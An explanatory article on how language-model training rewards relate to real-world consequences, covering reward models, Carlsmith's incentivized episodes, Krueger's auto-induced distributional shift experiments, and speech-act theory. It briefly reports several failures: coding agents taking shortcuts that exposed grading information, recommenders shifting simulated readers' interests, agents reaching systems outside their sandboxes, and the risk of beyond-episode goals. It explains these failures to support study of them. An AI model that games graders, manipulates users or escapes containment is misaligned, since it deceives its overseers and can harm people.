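# Episode outcomes and real-world consequences as targets of language-model reward

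## How a chat model is rewarded for a reply

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of writing, then train it on examples of requests with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or program gives it a numerical score, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score is the reward, and in ordinary conversation training it depends on the text of the request and the answer. Any effects on someone's health, money or plans would come later, and usually nobody acts on an answer written during training.

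Suppose a user asks whether to replace a failing boiler. Reply A says to replace it, while reply B says to have the valve checked first. A rater reads both and scores A 0.8 and B 0.6.

### From a prompt to an update

The user's question is the prompt, $x$, and the model's answer is the reply, $y$. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing replies. It gives every possible reply to a prompt a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the text before it. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities.

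The oldest rule for doing so is REINFORCE, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat as the foundation of the newer methods. The software samples some replies to a prompt, takes each reply's reward, subtracts a baseline $b$, and moves the network's weights in the direction that makes the reply more probable, by an amount proportional to what is left:

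$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. One common baseline is the average reward of the replies sampled for the same prompt. If the software sampled only A and B, the average is 0.7, so A counts for +0.1 and B for −0.1. B becomes less likely even though 0.6 is a perfectly respectable score. (Real groups are larger, often 16 replies.)

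Many training runs also divide by the spread of the scores within the group. This removes the effect of the gap's size, so with two replies, A would gain as much from scoring 0.61 against 0.60 as from scoring 0.8 against 0.6. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a full training recipe from Amazon, dropped that division when they trained a model to search the web, because it made small grading errors count as much as a real success. Their run without it did better at every matched check. How much a reward changes the probability of a reply therefore depends on what other replies the model wrote.

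### The objective

The update rule serves a goal that has hardly changed since Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set it out at OpenAI. In current notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward when prompts come from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and replies come from the policy. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's replies, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. Suppose training has doubled the probability of reply A, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the penalty for A is about 0.07,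 which lowers its reward from 0.8 to 0.73.

Developers add the penalty because they don't fully trust $r$. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward was still valid. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly says that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward and get no better at the task. Developers sometimes omit the penalty when the reward is hard to exploit. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for mathematics and used a small one for web search.

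Ziegler and colleagues define $r$ as a function from $X \times Y$ to the real numbers, where $X$ and $Y$ are sets of strings. It takes two pieces of text, the prompt and the reply, and returns a number. It has no input for the boiler, the user's savings or the weather in January. Two users who type the same question and receive the same reply generate the same reward, even if one has a cracked heat exchanger and the other a stuck valve. A rater may know a good deal about boilers, and may score A partly on a guess about what will happen to people who follow it, but that guess enters $r$ through the rater's score.

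### Fitting a reward model to choices

People are too slow to score every reply. In the 2019 experiments, each training run used two million prompt-and-reply pairs, while the largest set of human judgements held about 60,000 comparisons. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which then scores everything the policy writes.

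Raters usually choose between replies instead of scoring them. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent numbers, so they asked raters to pick the best of several replies. The boiler rater who gives 0.8 and 0.6 is a simplification. A real rater would more likely just pick A, and the numbers would come from the reward model.

To get from choices to numbers, developers assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

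$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0.2, such as between rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, corresponds to a 55% chance that a rater prefers A. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If nine raters in ten chose A, the best-fitting gap would be about 2.2.

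This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same, so developers have to set the zero point by convention. A score of 0.8 therefore measures how a group of raters judges one reply relative to others, not an amount of anything, such as pounds saved or hours of heating.

The best-known use of this method is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe was reused for ChatGPT with slight changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked the model's replies. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Other people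 had written most of the prompts, and according to the paper, a contractor's reading of a request could differ from what the user meant.

### One prompt, one reply, one score

The InstructGPT paper calls its set-up a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where each pull of the lever is independent of the last. The environment presents a random prompt, the model replies, and the environment then "produces a reward determined by the reward model and ends the episode." An episode here is one unit of training, from the prompt to the reward, though some authors draw its boundary elsewhere.

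This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. A program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart acts many times, and each push changes the position from which it must act next. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on learning from human feedback published in print in July 2026, notes that in the standard chat set-up the model's reply does not determine the next prompt. That prompt is drawn separately from the collection. There is also no discounting, the usual way of weighing early rewards against late ones, because there is only one reward. Zhang and colleagues express this by setting the episode length to one step.

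One can also describe the same training by treating each token as a separate action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training divides credit among a model's actions, describes it this way for models that reason at length before they answer. The reward still arrives only when the reply is complete, so the episode includes no more of the world under this description.

### What developers use now

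The 2022 recipe is still used, now alongside other kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds in current use: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics, which are explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to a reply.

Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless was chat rated in the usual way, with no use of tools. They think this left gaps in how the model behaved when it could use tools, and Anthropic has since broadened its mix of training environments.

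Rufus-Air shows what a full sequence looks like. Chang and colleagues began with a publicly available base model, trained it on example answers, and then put it through seven stages of reinforcement learning in this order:

| Stage | What gets a score | How the score arises |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The final answer | A program checks it: 1 or 0 |
| Coding | The program in the reply | Up to 50 tests: 1 if all pass, otherwise 0 |
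| Instruction following | The reply to the last message | Code and an AI judge check a list of conditions: 1 only if all hold |
| General tool use | The state of a simulated service at the end | A program checks it: 1 or 0 |
| Software work | The state of a closed-off computer at the end | Tests: 1 if all pass, otherwise 0 |
| Web search | The final answer | An AI judge compares it with a known answer and can give part marks |
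| Open-ended chat | The prompt and the reply | A reward model |

In the tool-use stage, the model acts on simulated services as well as writing text. For example, one task on a simulated music-streaming site is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. The model calls the site's functions, which change a database, and when the episode ends a program checks whether the database meets the task's criteria. The reward therefore depends on a change the model made, but the change is to a test database, and the playlist has no real listeners.

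Tasks of this sort can run to a hundred or more actions with a single reward at the end. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, gives one outcome reward to a whole session, which may contain many replies, and assigns the credit across all of them. A longer episode includes more of the consequences of an early action, up to the point where the session ends.

The boiler question doesn't fit any of the first six rows very well, because it has no answer key and no test to run. A developer could write a rubric (does the reply ask how old the boiler is? does it mention the risk of a gas leak?) for an AI judge to apply, but the judge would base its score on the text of the reply, as the human rater did. The question more likely belongs in the last row. Chang and colleagues put that stage last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and they wanted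 to expose the model to it as briefly as possible. They also collected no new human ratings for it and used a reward model that another group had already released.

### Two timelines

For the boiler question, the order of events in training and in use looks like this:

```
Training:  prompt → reply → score → update
Use:       prompt → reply → the user's decision → the winter's bills
```

The first line ends when the software updates the weights. On the second line, a real person reads the reply, and weeks or months pass. If the user follows A and only the valve was faulty, they have bought a boiler they did not need. If they follow B, they may pay for a new valve and have the boiler fail in January anyway. Neither outcome changes A's 0.8 or B's 0.6. The bills could affect a later round of training only if a developer collected them and turned them into a reward.

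Consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it more generally as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. On the version that counts actual results, whether giving the user reply A was right depends on how things turned out on the second line, regardless of the rater's score on the first.

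## What an episode is, and what its outcome is

The winter's bills fall outside training because the developer ends the episode at the score, though the developer could choose a different endpoint. Most definitions in reinforcement learning describe an episode as the states between an initial and a terminal state. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, that these definitions don't specify how to choose the terminal state. He therefore distinguishes the unit that designers call an episode from the span of time that training responds to.

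### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the designers choose to call an episode, with reward given at the end. For a chess program it might be a game, and for a chat model a reply or a conversation.

The incentivized episode depends on how training works, whatever the designers call their units. Take something the model does at a given moment. Its incentivized episode is the stretch of time afterwards whose results can causally affect the updates to the model, so that training can penalise the model for neglecting them. Carlsmith spells out "causally" with gold coins: the model acts, the action yields some number of coins, and the software then applies an update that depends on how many there were. The coins have to come first. (An update can also depend on someone's forecast of the coins, but the definition leaves that case out.)

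This limits how long an episode can be. If a training run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, no incentivized episode in it can last longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can change an update made before then. If, unusually, a household acted on reply A on 2 January and the developer tracked the results, a gas bill in March could affect training, but a breakdown the following January could not. For a reply written on 30 June, the limit is a single day. In ordinary chat training, the episode ends when the reply is scored.

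Designers tend to choose episodes that match the span over which training incentivizes the model to optimize. They give reward at the end, reset the environment, and leave no obvious way for one episode to affect the next. If they choose the unit badly, the two no longer match. For example, someone could call the prediction of a single token an episode, but training also shapes a language model's processing at one token to help with later tokens. The incentivized span is therefore longer than one token.

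Carlsmith discusses a general argument that the two must differ whenever a model can influence its own future rewards. The argument is that if a model can accept less reward now to get more later, training will reinforce whatever habits lead it to make that trade. After consulting several researchers, Carlsmith concludes that the argument fails for at least some algorithms.

### An agent that plays against its own past

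Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each day an agent either cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did the day before. Its reward depends on both days:

| | Defects today | Cooperates today |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected yesterday** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated yesterday** | 1/2 | 0 |

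Defecting always raises today's reward by half a point, but it lowers tomorrow's by a full point. An agent that cooperates every day gets 0 a day and one that defects every day gets −1/2, so cooperation is better in the long run.

Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm counts only the same day's reward. They wanted the agent to defect, because defection indicates that the incentive stays within one day.

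Plain REINFORCE, the update rule described earlier, learned to defect. The reason is easier to see with the numbers in Carlsmith's retelling, where each day the agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Suppose the agent currently cooperates half the time. Its average reward is 5.5, which can serve as the baseline:

| Yesterday | Today | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
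|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 10 | +4.5 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 11 | +5.5 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 0 | −5.5 |
| Defected | Defects | 1 | −4.5 |

Training favors defection on average, even though the top row makes cooperation more likely. Carlsmith worries about the top row in a footnote, because a day that starts with a gift of 10 goes better than expected, and training might therefore strengthen the policy that led to it. But defection gets a bigger boost on such a day, and cooperation takes a bigger loss on a day without the gift, so cooperation averages −0.5 and defection +0.5. Today's choice can't change what the agent did yesterday, so the gift adds the same amount to both actions, and they differ only by the 1 point for defecting.

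Agents trained with other algorithms did cooperate. In population-based training, many agents learn side by side, and the worst-scoring fifth are replaced at regular intervals with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Krueger and colleagues added this to REINFORCE and often got cooperation, provided that the population was large and the intervals were short. They suggest this may be because the copying step can compare agents' scores over more than one day, and because agents that cooperate today probably cooperated yesterday too, so they tend to start from a better position. To test the first explanation, they replaced the copying step with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over several days. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the period was longer than one day.

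The stranger result came from Q-learning, an algorithm that here keeps an average of the rewards received for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Even with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero, it ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually cooperates tends to do so after another day of cooperation, so most of its cooperative days score 0. If it switches to defection, it gets 1/2 once and then −1/2 for as long as it continues, which lowers defection's average until the agent switches back. In the cooperative runs, both averages hovered around −0.07. Krueger and colleagues had given the agent an invented memory of a bad day of defection and started it after a day of cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always defected. The result therefore shows that such leaks can occur even with a discount factor of zero, but not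 that they are common.

They also tried to remedy this by rotating the agents through separate copies of the game, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to another. This mostly removed the cooperation, although they still saw up to 20% with ten agents and the shortest interval.

In standard chat training, the next prompt doesn't depend on the last reply, so very little carries over between episodes except the raters. Krueger and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback could improve its scores by changing what people prefer. By the arithmetic above, REINFORCE would not systematically credit a reply for making raters easier to please next week, but an outer loop might.

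Developers run an informal outer loop whenever they train several models, test them and keep the best. Carlsmith thinks this selection is generally weak compared with the updates. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives it more weight and argues that earlier discussion paid it too little attention. The size of the effect is unclear, but it matters for the boiler example. If a company withdrew a model because customers complained about its advice, what happened in people's homes would have affected which weights stayed in use, even though no reward had changed.

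### Episodes joined together on purpose

Some designers want the incentive to cross the boundary. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small language model up to three attempts at the same puzzle or shopping task. They call each attempt an episode. After a failed attempt the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in its context for the next one. The return credited to an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

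$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from the rest of that attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward from the whole of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. They set $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to 0.6. Ignoring the discount within each attempt, an action in a failed first attempt therefore earns 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds, or 0.36 if only the third does. A losing move in the game MineSweeper can pay off if it reveals something useful.

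This raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated web shop, with the same number of attempts per update as ordinary training. The intuitive episode is a single attempt, while the incentivized episode runs to the end of the last attempt.

*MAGE* (2026) describes a related method that rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before and also passes credit back to earlier attempts. If the first attempt scores 0.2 and the second 0.9, the second receives 0.7. Without discounting, the first receives 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, which equals the final score regardless of what the first attempt scored.

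### An objection to the incentivized episode

Carlsmith describes the incentivized episode as a unit for which we know "by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about anything that happens after the episode ends. A commenter on his post of this section thinks the concept is confused, arguing that defining an episode by which events influence the updates doesn't establish what those updates will make the model care about.

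The commenter's main example is a developer who has excellent tools for reading a network's internal workings and uses them to reward any pattern that amounts to caring about next year. Every reward arrives within minutes, yet training would push the model towards concern for next year about as directly as anything could. In less contrived cases, concern for later results might tend to go with high scores now, and training would then favour it. The commenter proposes the name "incentivizing episode" for the period that does the incentivizing.

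This seems right as far as it goes, and Carlsmith concedes part of it in the post. A company could give quick rewards for actions that look good for long-term profit, and the policy with the highest reward might then be one that pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that it is natural to say training "directly pressures" the model towards that goal, but he still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because later profits don't affect the updates. That usage is coherent, but it doesn't imply that such goals are unlikely, because knowing which events can affect an update isn't enough to establish what the trained model aims at.

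The commenter also says that the end of training is the only limit known by definition. For example, in Krueger's game, cooperating today raises tomorrow's reward, which affects tomorrow's update, so on a literal reading of "causally affect" the incentivized episode lasts until training stops. Yet REINFORCE learns to defect. The definition therefore needs a further condition that later results count only if they systematically lead training to strengthen or weaken the action that caused them. Under REINFORCE, the gift of 10 fails this condition because it favours neither action. The incentivized episode can end before training does, but establishing that limit requires working through the algorithm.

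Another reader, commenting on a copy of Carlsmith's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests thinking of an episode as everything on a causal path from the model's action to its reward. This limits the episode in space as well as time. During a two-hour task, an agent may cause many things that never affect its reward, and these fall outside the episode even though they happen before the task ends.

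### Three things called an outcome

Researchers often describe language-model training as "outcome-based", meaning that it scores the model's output rather than what happens to people. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines outcome supervision as feedback given only after the final output, on either the final result or the overall quality of the reasoning. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that learning from human preferences typically counts as outcome supervision, because the rater judges the whole reply.

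Suppose reply A is that the user should replace the boiler because it is 15 years old and parts are hard to find. Outcome supervision gives the finished reply one score, while process supervision scores the claim about age, the claim about parts and the conclusion separately. Both can be done without knowing what later happened to the boiler.

The choice between rewarding final answers and rewarding reasoning steps still affects what a model learns. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school mathematics. Without a reward model, training on final answers gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time, against 22.3% for imitating human solutions step by step. The methods differed much more in how often a right answer came from faulty reasoning, which a check on the answer alone can't detect. Among solutions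 with the right final answer, at least 12.4% contained a mistaken step when reinforcement learning used final answers directly, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

*Let's Verify Step by Step (2023)* compared reward models by using each to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem, and those trained with process supervision did better at every amount of training data. Jia and colleagues later proved that outcome supervision isn't inherently much harder to learn from than process supervision, if the training data cover the situations that the new policy will lead to. Their error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. They suspect that any remaining gap between the two methods comes from the algorithms.

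These choices concern how to divide up a text, and the same solution could count as one episode or ten. In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues treat each reasoning step as a separate episode. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, a reward model picks one, and the process repeats.

"Outcome" can also mean the score. When Jia and colleagues write outcome supervision as data, the outcome appears as a single number, the total reward for the sequence. And in ordinary speech the outcome of advice is what comes of it. For reply A the three meanings come apart like this:

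| Meaning of "outcome" | For reply A | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| The finished text | Advice to replace the boiler | When the model writes the last token |
| The score | 0.8 | When the rater or reward model has judged the text |
| The effects in the world | A purchase, a warm or cold house, a bill | Weeks or months after a user reads the advice |

The first two rows are complete before any user sees the reply, so only the last row requires a user. The text is the episode result, and the 0.8 is a judgement of that text.

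### A coding task in a sandbox

Chat makes the division look cleaner than it is. When a model acts on a computer, the episode result includes changes to the machine. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, train coding agents on tasks that consist of a problem statement, a code repository and a program that checks the work. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over many turns. The reward is then

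$$r(x,\tau) = V_x(s_{T+1}) \in \{0,1\}$$

where $\tau$ is the record of the session, $s_{T+1}$ is the state after the last action and $V_x$ is the checker. The chat reward took two pieces of text, whereas this one depends on the condition of a machine.

That condition can include files, installed packages, configuration and running processes, which *SWE-Residual (2026)* lists among the things an agent's work can change. *Terminal-World (2026)* uses checkers that run in the same sandbox after the agent has finished and don't use its messages. Under such a checker, an agent that fixed the bug but described the fix wrongly would still get full reward.

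As with the playlist on the simulated music site, the reward depends on something the model changed, but the change stays inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that exists for the task. Du and colleagues start every trial in a fresh sandbox, and the one in *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a guide to this kind of training, has no internet connection. No customer runs the software and no colleague maintains it later, so the tests are used as a substitute for their judgment, sometimes a poor one. Du and colleagues found agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information, so they now hide the repository's history while the agent works and keep the network controls where the agent can't change them.

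Starting each episode in a fresh environment matters as much as sealing it off. *SWE-Residual* describes an evaluation in which one agent inherits the machine another agent used, including any half-finished work. If developers trained agents in such a chain, the second agent would have to deal with any mess the first one left, much as in Krueger's game. Training would reliably discourage the first agent from leaving a mess only if the second agent's score counted towards the reward for the first agent's actions.

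### A conversation with a simulated user

A reply can affect later messages in the conversation. Suppose a developer has a second language model play the owner of the boiler. The chat model first asks how old the boiler is, the simulated owner says 15 years, and the chat model then gives its advice. A reward at the end of the conversation can credit the opening question for making better advice possible. If the developer instead scores each turn separately and shares no credit between turns, the question's reward doesn't depend on the later advice. The designers might call the whole conversation an episode in both cases, but the incentivized episode is the whole conversation in the first case and a single turn in the second.

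The owner's answer is part of the episode, and it is a real effect of the question on the simulator, though not on a person. The developer could then have the simulated owner report that the new boiler worked well all winter, but that report would also be text from a language model, and its accuracy would depend on what the simulator had learned about boilers.

Simulated users can also change in ways that outlast a single exchange. Krueger and colleagues built a crude simulated news service in which showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the articles they saw returned more often. The recommender learned only to predict which article a reader would select. When population-based training also copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests and the mix of readers who stayed also drifted faster.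 The recommenders were not explicitly rewarded for changing readers, but changed readers were easier to predict, so population-based training could favor recommenders that changed them. Rotating the recommenders between copies of the service didn't fix this.

### A task that touches a live system

Suppose the training task is to order a replacement valve, and a set-up mistake connects the agent to a real shop. The checker finds an order confirmation and gives a reward of 1, which ends the episode. A courier delivers the unwanted valve three days later.

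The delivery is a real-world consequence of an action taken during training, but it is outside the incentivized episode because it doesn't affect the reward. Immediate effects can fall outside too. If the order took the last valve in stock, another customer could go without one before the checker had even run, and the reward would still be 1. An episode limits which effects count toward the reward, but it doesn't limit what the model's actions can cause. In 2026, AI companies reported that their agents had affected systems outside the test environments meant to contain them. If a developer waited three days and scored the delivery as well, the incentivized episode would include the delivery, but the reward still wouldn't depend on whether the other customer got a valve.

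## A reply as a speech act with effects outside the episode

An agent that orders a valve affects the world through the shop's systems, but a chat reply usually has to work through a reader, who must understand it, believe it and act on it. Philosophers of language have terms for these steps from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin asked in what sense saying something is also doing something, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise", and distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with a single utterance.

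### Three acts in one reply

The locutionary act is saying words with a particular sense and reference. In Reply A, the words mean that the user should replace the boiler because it is 15 years old and parts are hard to find. A reader knows from the prompt that "the boiler" refers to the one in the user's house.

The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying those words, such as asking, advising, warning or promising. Austin calls this the force of an utterance, as distinct from its meaning. Someone can understand "It is going to charge" and still not know whether the speaker meant it as a warning. Similarly, "boilers of that age often fail in cold weather" might be information or a warning to act before winter. Reply A has the force of advice, though the part about spares is also an assertion.

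The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying the words, such as convincing, deterring, alarming or misleading someone. Austin's definition covers intended and unintended effects on the feelings, thoughts or actions of the audience, the speaker or anyone else. The advice in A has persuaded the user if they buy a boiler after reading it, and has alarmed them if they lie awake thinking about the cost.

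Austin offers a rough way to tell the last two acts apart. A speaker can make the force of an utterance explicit by saying "I advise you to replace it" or "I warn you that it may leak", but cannot persuade someone just by saying "I hereby persuade you to replace it", because persuasion depends on the effect on the hearer.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on unfounded assertions by language models, applies the scheme to a chatbot that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The locutionary act is producing the sentence. The illocutionary act is asserting it, which implies knowledge the chatbot doesn't have, and the perlocutionary act is inducing the user to rely on it. If the user instead checks the calendar and finds that the meeting is at 4, the chatbot hasn't achieved this last act. Austin distinguishes attempting an act from achieving it, and there is a perlocutionary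 effect only if something actually happens to someone.

### What a rater can tell from the text

According to Austin, a judge who hears what someone said should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts they performed, "but not what perlocutionary acts were achieved." A person who rates chat replies is in much the same position:

| Act | In reply A | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
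| Locutionary | A sentence about this boiler, its age and its parts | The text, plus the prompt |
| Illocutionary | Advice to replace it | The text, the prompt and ordinary conventions about giving advice |
| Perlocutionary | The user believes it, worries about it or buys a boiler | What happens to the user |

The division isn't exact. Austin holds that a speaker has warned an audience only if the audience hears the words and takes them in the right sense, which he calls uptake. If reply A also mentioned the danger of a gas leak in its last line, a rater could tell that a competent reader would take the line as a warning, but not whether this user read that far. Raters can also mistake the force of a reply by misreading the request, as the InstructGPT team acknowledged about its contractors. More information about the conversation would correct that kind of mistake, but it would only improve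 the rater's guess about the third row, because the user hasn't done anything yet.

Suppose three people ask the same question and get reply A. The first already suspected that the boiler was failing and has £3,000 in savings, so they order a new one that evening. The second believes the advice but can't afford to follow it, and spends November worrying without calling anyone. The third doesn't trust chatbots on plumbing and phones a heating engineer, who replaces the valve. The reply and its force are the same in all three cases, but the effects differ because of what each person believed, what they could pay for and whom they called. Reply A's score is 0.8 in all three cases, even though the third person did best by ignoring the advice.

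Austin also points out that when an utterance invites a response, the response is a second act, often by another person. "I ordered him and he obeyed" reports two acts, whereas "I got him to obey" makes the obedience part of what the speaker did and generally implies some further inducement or pressure. So "the chatbot got them to buy a boiler" is a stronger claim than "the chatbot advised it and they bought one", and the purchase alone doesn't establish it, because the first person might have bought the boiler anyway.

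Consequences can also run on indefinitely. In Austin's example, one can truthfully describe the same act as moving a finger, pulling a trigger, firing a gun or shooting a donkey. Austin thinks speech differs from physical action here, because there is a regular break between the act of saying something and what comes of it. Verbs such as "advise" and "warn" name the act up to that break and stop. Ordinary chat training ends its episode at about the same place, with a complete reply whose force a rater can judge. A coding agent's work has no comparable break. Editing a file, passing a test and crashing a customer's website are all changes to machines, so the designers have to decide where to stop counting. (When an agent's text is a command that a computer executes, the result doesn't depend on a reader's understanding, so "perlocutionary" isn't really the word for it.)

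### Effects on reading and effects later

Perlocutionary effects can occur when a system produces its output or afterwards. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) call these first-order and second-order effects when discussing text that stereotypes or demeans social groups. They observe that researchers sometimes use "harm" for what a system writes and sometimes for what the writing does to people. They treat stereotyping as an illocutionary act and the harm as its perlocutionary effect.

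In the boiler example, the user's alarm at reading that parts are hard to find is a first-order effect, while the purchase, the temperature of the house and the bills are second-order effects.

Corvi and colleagues hold that a stereotyping output entrenches a social hierarchy at the moment the system produces it. They count this effect as first-order, and it doesn't obviously require a reader. Their claim is hard to apply to training, in which a model writes a great many replies that no person ever reads. The boiler advice in reply A is different, because it can mislead only people who come across it, directly or second-hand.

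They also give reasons to doubt that anyone can infer an utterance's effects from its text. An utterance can have any number of effects, and the words and setting aren't always enough to predict them. In their example, someone asked "Can you pass the salt?" might pass the salt, throw it, pass the pepper or pour the salt on the floor. They also discuss a reduced ability to take part in public debate, which earlier work had listed as a harm alongside stereotyping, and conclude that researchers can't measure it from a system's outputs alone. The best method is probably to study how people behave over time under different experimental conditions. This takes much more work than scoring a reply, and it requires people who have used the system.

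Even an effect that occurs during the conversation may have to be measured in the person who receives the reply. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who briefly discussed emotional topics with a chatbot to people who spent the same time writing in a journal. It found that the conversations improved how people felt at the time. The paper notes that most earlier studies in the area had people rate chatbot outputs in isolation. A rater can judge whether an output sounds kind, but may not be able to tell from it whether the recipient felt better.

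Whether an effect is first-order or second-order doesn't determine whether it falls inside the episode. In a long training conversation, a simulated owner's answer can count towards the reward even if it comes well after the question that prompted it. A real user's brief alarm is immediate, but it falls outside every episode if nobody records it.

### Whether language models perform speech acts

Some philosophers would object to this vocabulary because they think a language model doesn't advise or warn anyone. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the dispute for one kind of speech act, assertion.

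They give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, being informative is arguably part of the function of a chatbot's outputs. Second, chatbots appear to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and people who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" already assume that it presented a falsehood as a fact. Third, chatbots behave rather like people who assert things, since they defend a claim when challenged and often retract it when shown to be wrong.

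Williams and Bayne list four objections to this view: that a speaker must understand the words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what the hearer thinks, and be answerable to the norms of assertion. They cite the philosopher Reto Gubelmann among those who make the point about intentions. Their example is a group of ants that happen to spell out in the sand that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad. The sentence is true, but the ants haven't told anyone anything. On this view, reply A is like the writing in the sand, however good its advice is.

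One can deny that a model speaks and still hold that its output has meaning. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, reports a separate argument by Gubelmann that the meaning of utterances depends on a community's norms for using language, and that these norms leave traces in training data that a model can in principle learn.

Tiehen offers a newer denial in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), which leaves open whether models have intentions. The argument assumes that a speaker who asserts something intends to cause a belief in the hearer, partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. Such an intention is about mental states, so it requires a theory of mind, an understanding of how beliefs, desires and actions are connected. Tiehen takes this to be a theory about causes and, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, argues that a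 system can't learn about causes from statistical associations alone. Tiehen concludes that language models have no theory of mind and can't assert, request or promise.

GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly answered 93% of a set of questions about six nested levels of mental states, compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen argues that a model can do this by learning the statistical relations among words such as "belief" and "intention", without understanding the states they name.

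The premise about causes looks like the weakest part of this argument. Pearl's point applies to systems that learn only from observational data. The coding agents described earlier change a file, run the tests and receive a reward that depends on the result, which is much closer to an experiment than to passive observation. This doesn't show that such agents form the intentions Tiehen's analysis requires, but it weakens the claim that they couldn't in principle.

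Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and the child answers "zoo!", it isn't clear whether the child has asserted anything. The child has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and has those only in part. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and think chatbots belong in the same broad category, with a different mix of abilities.

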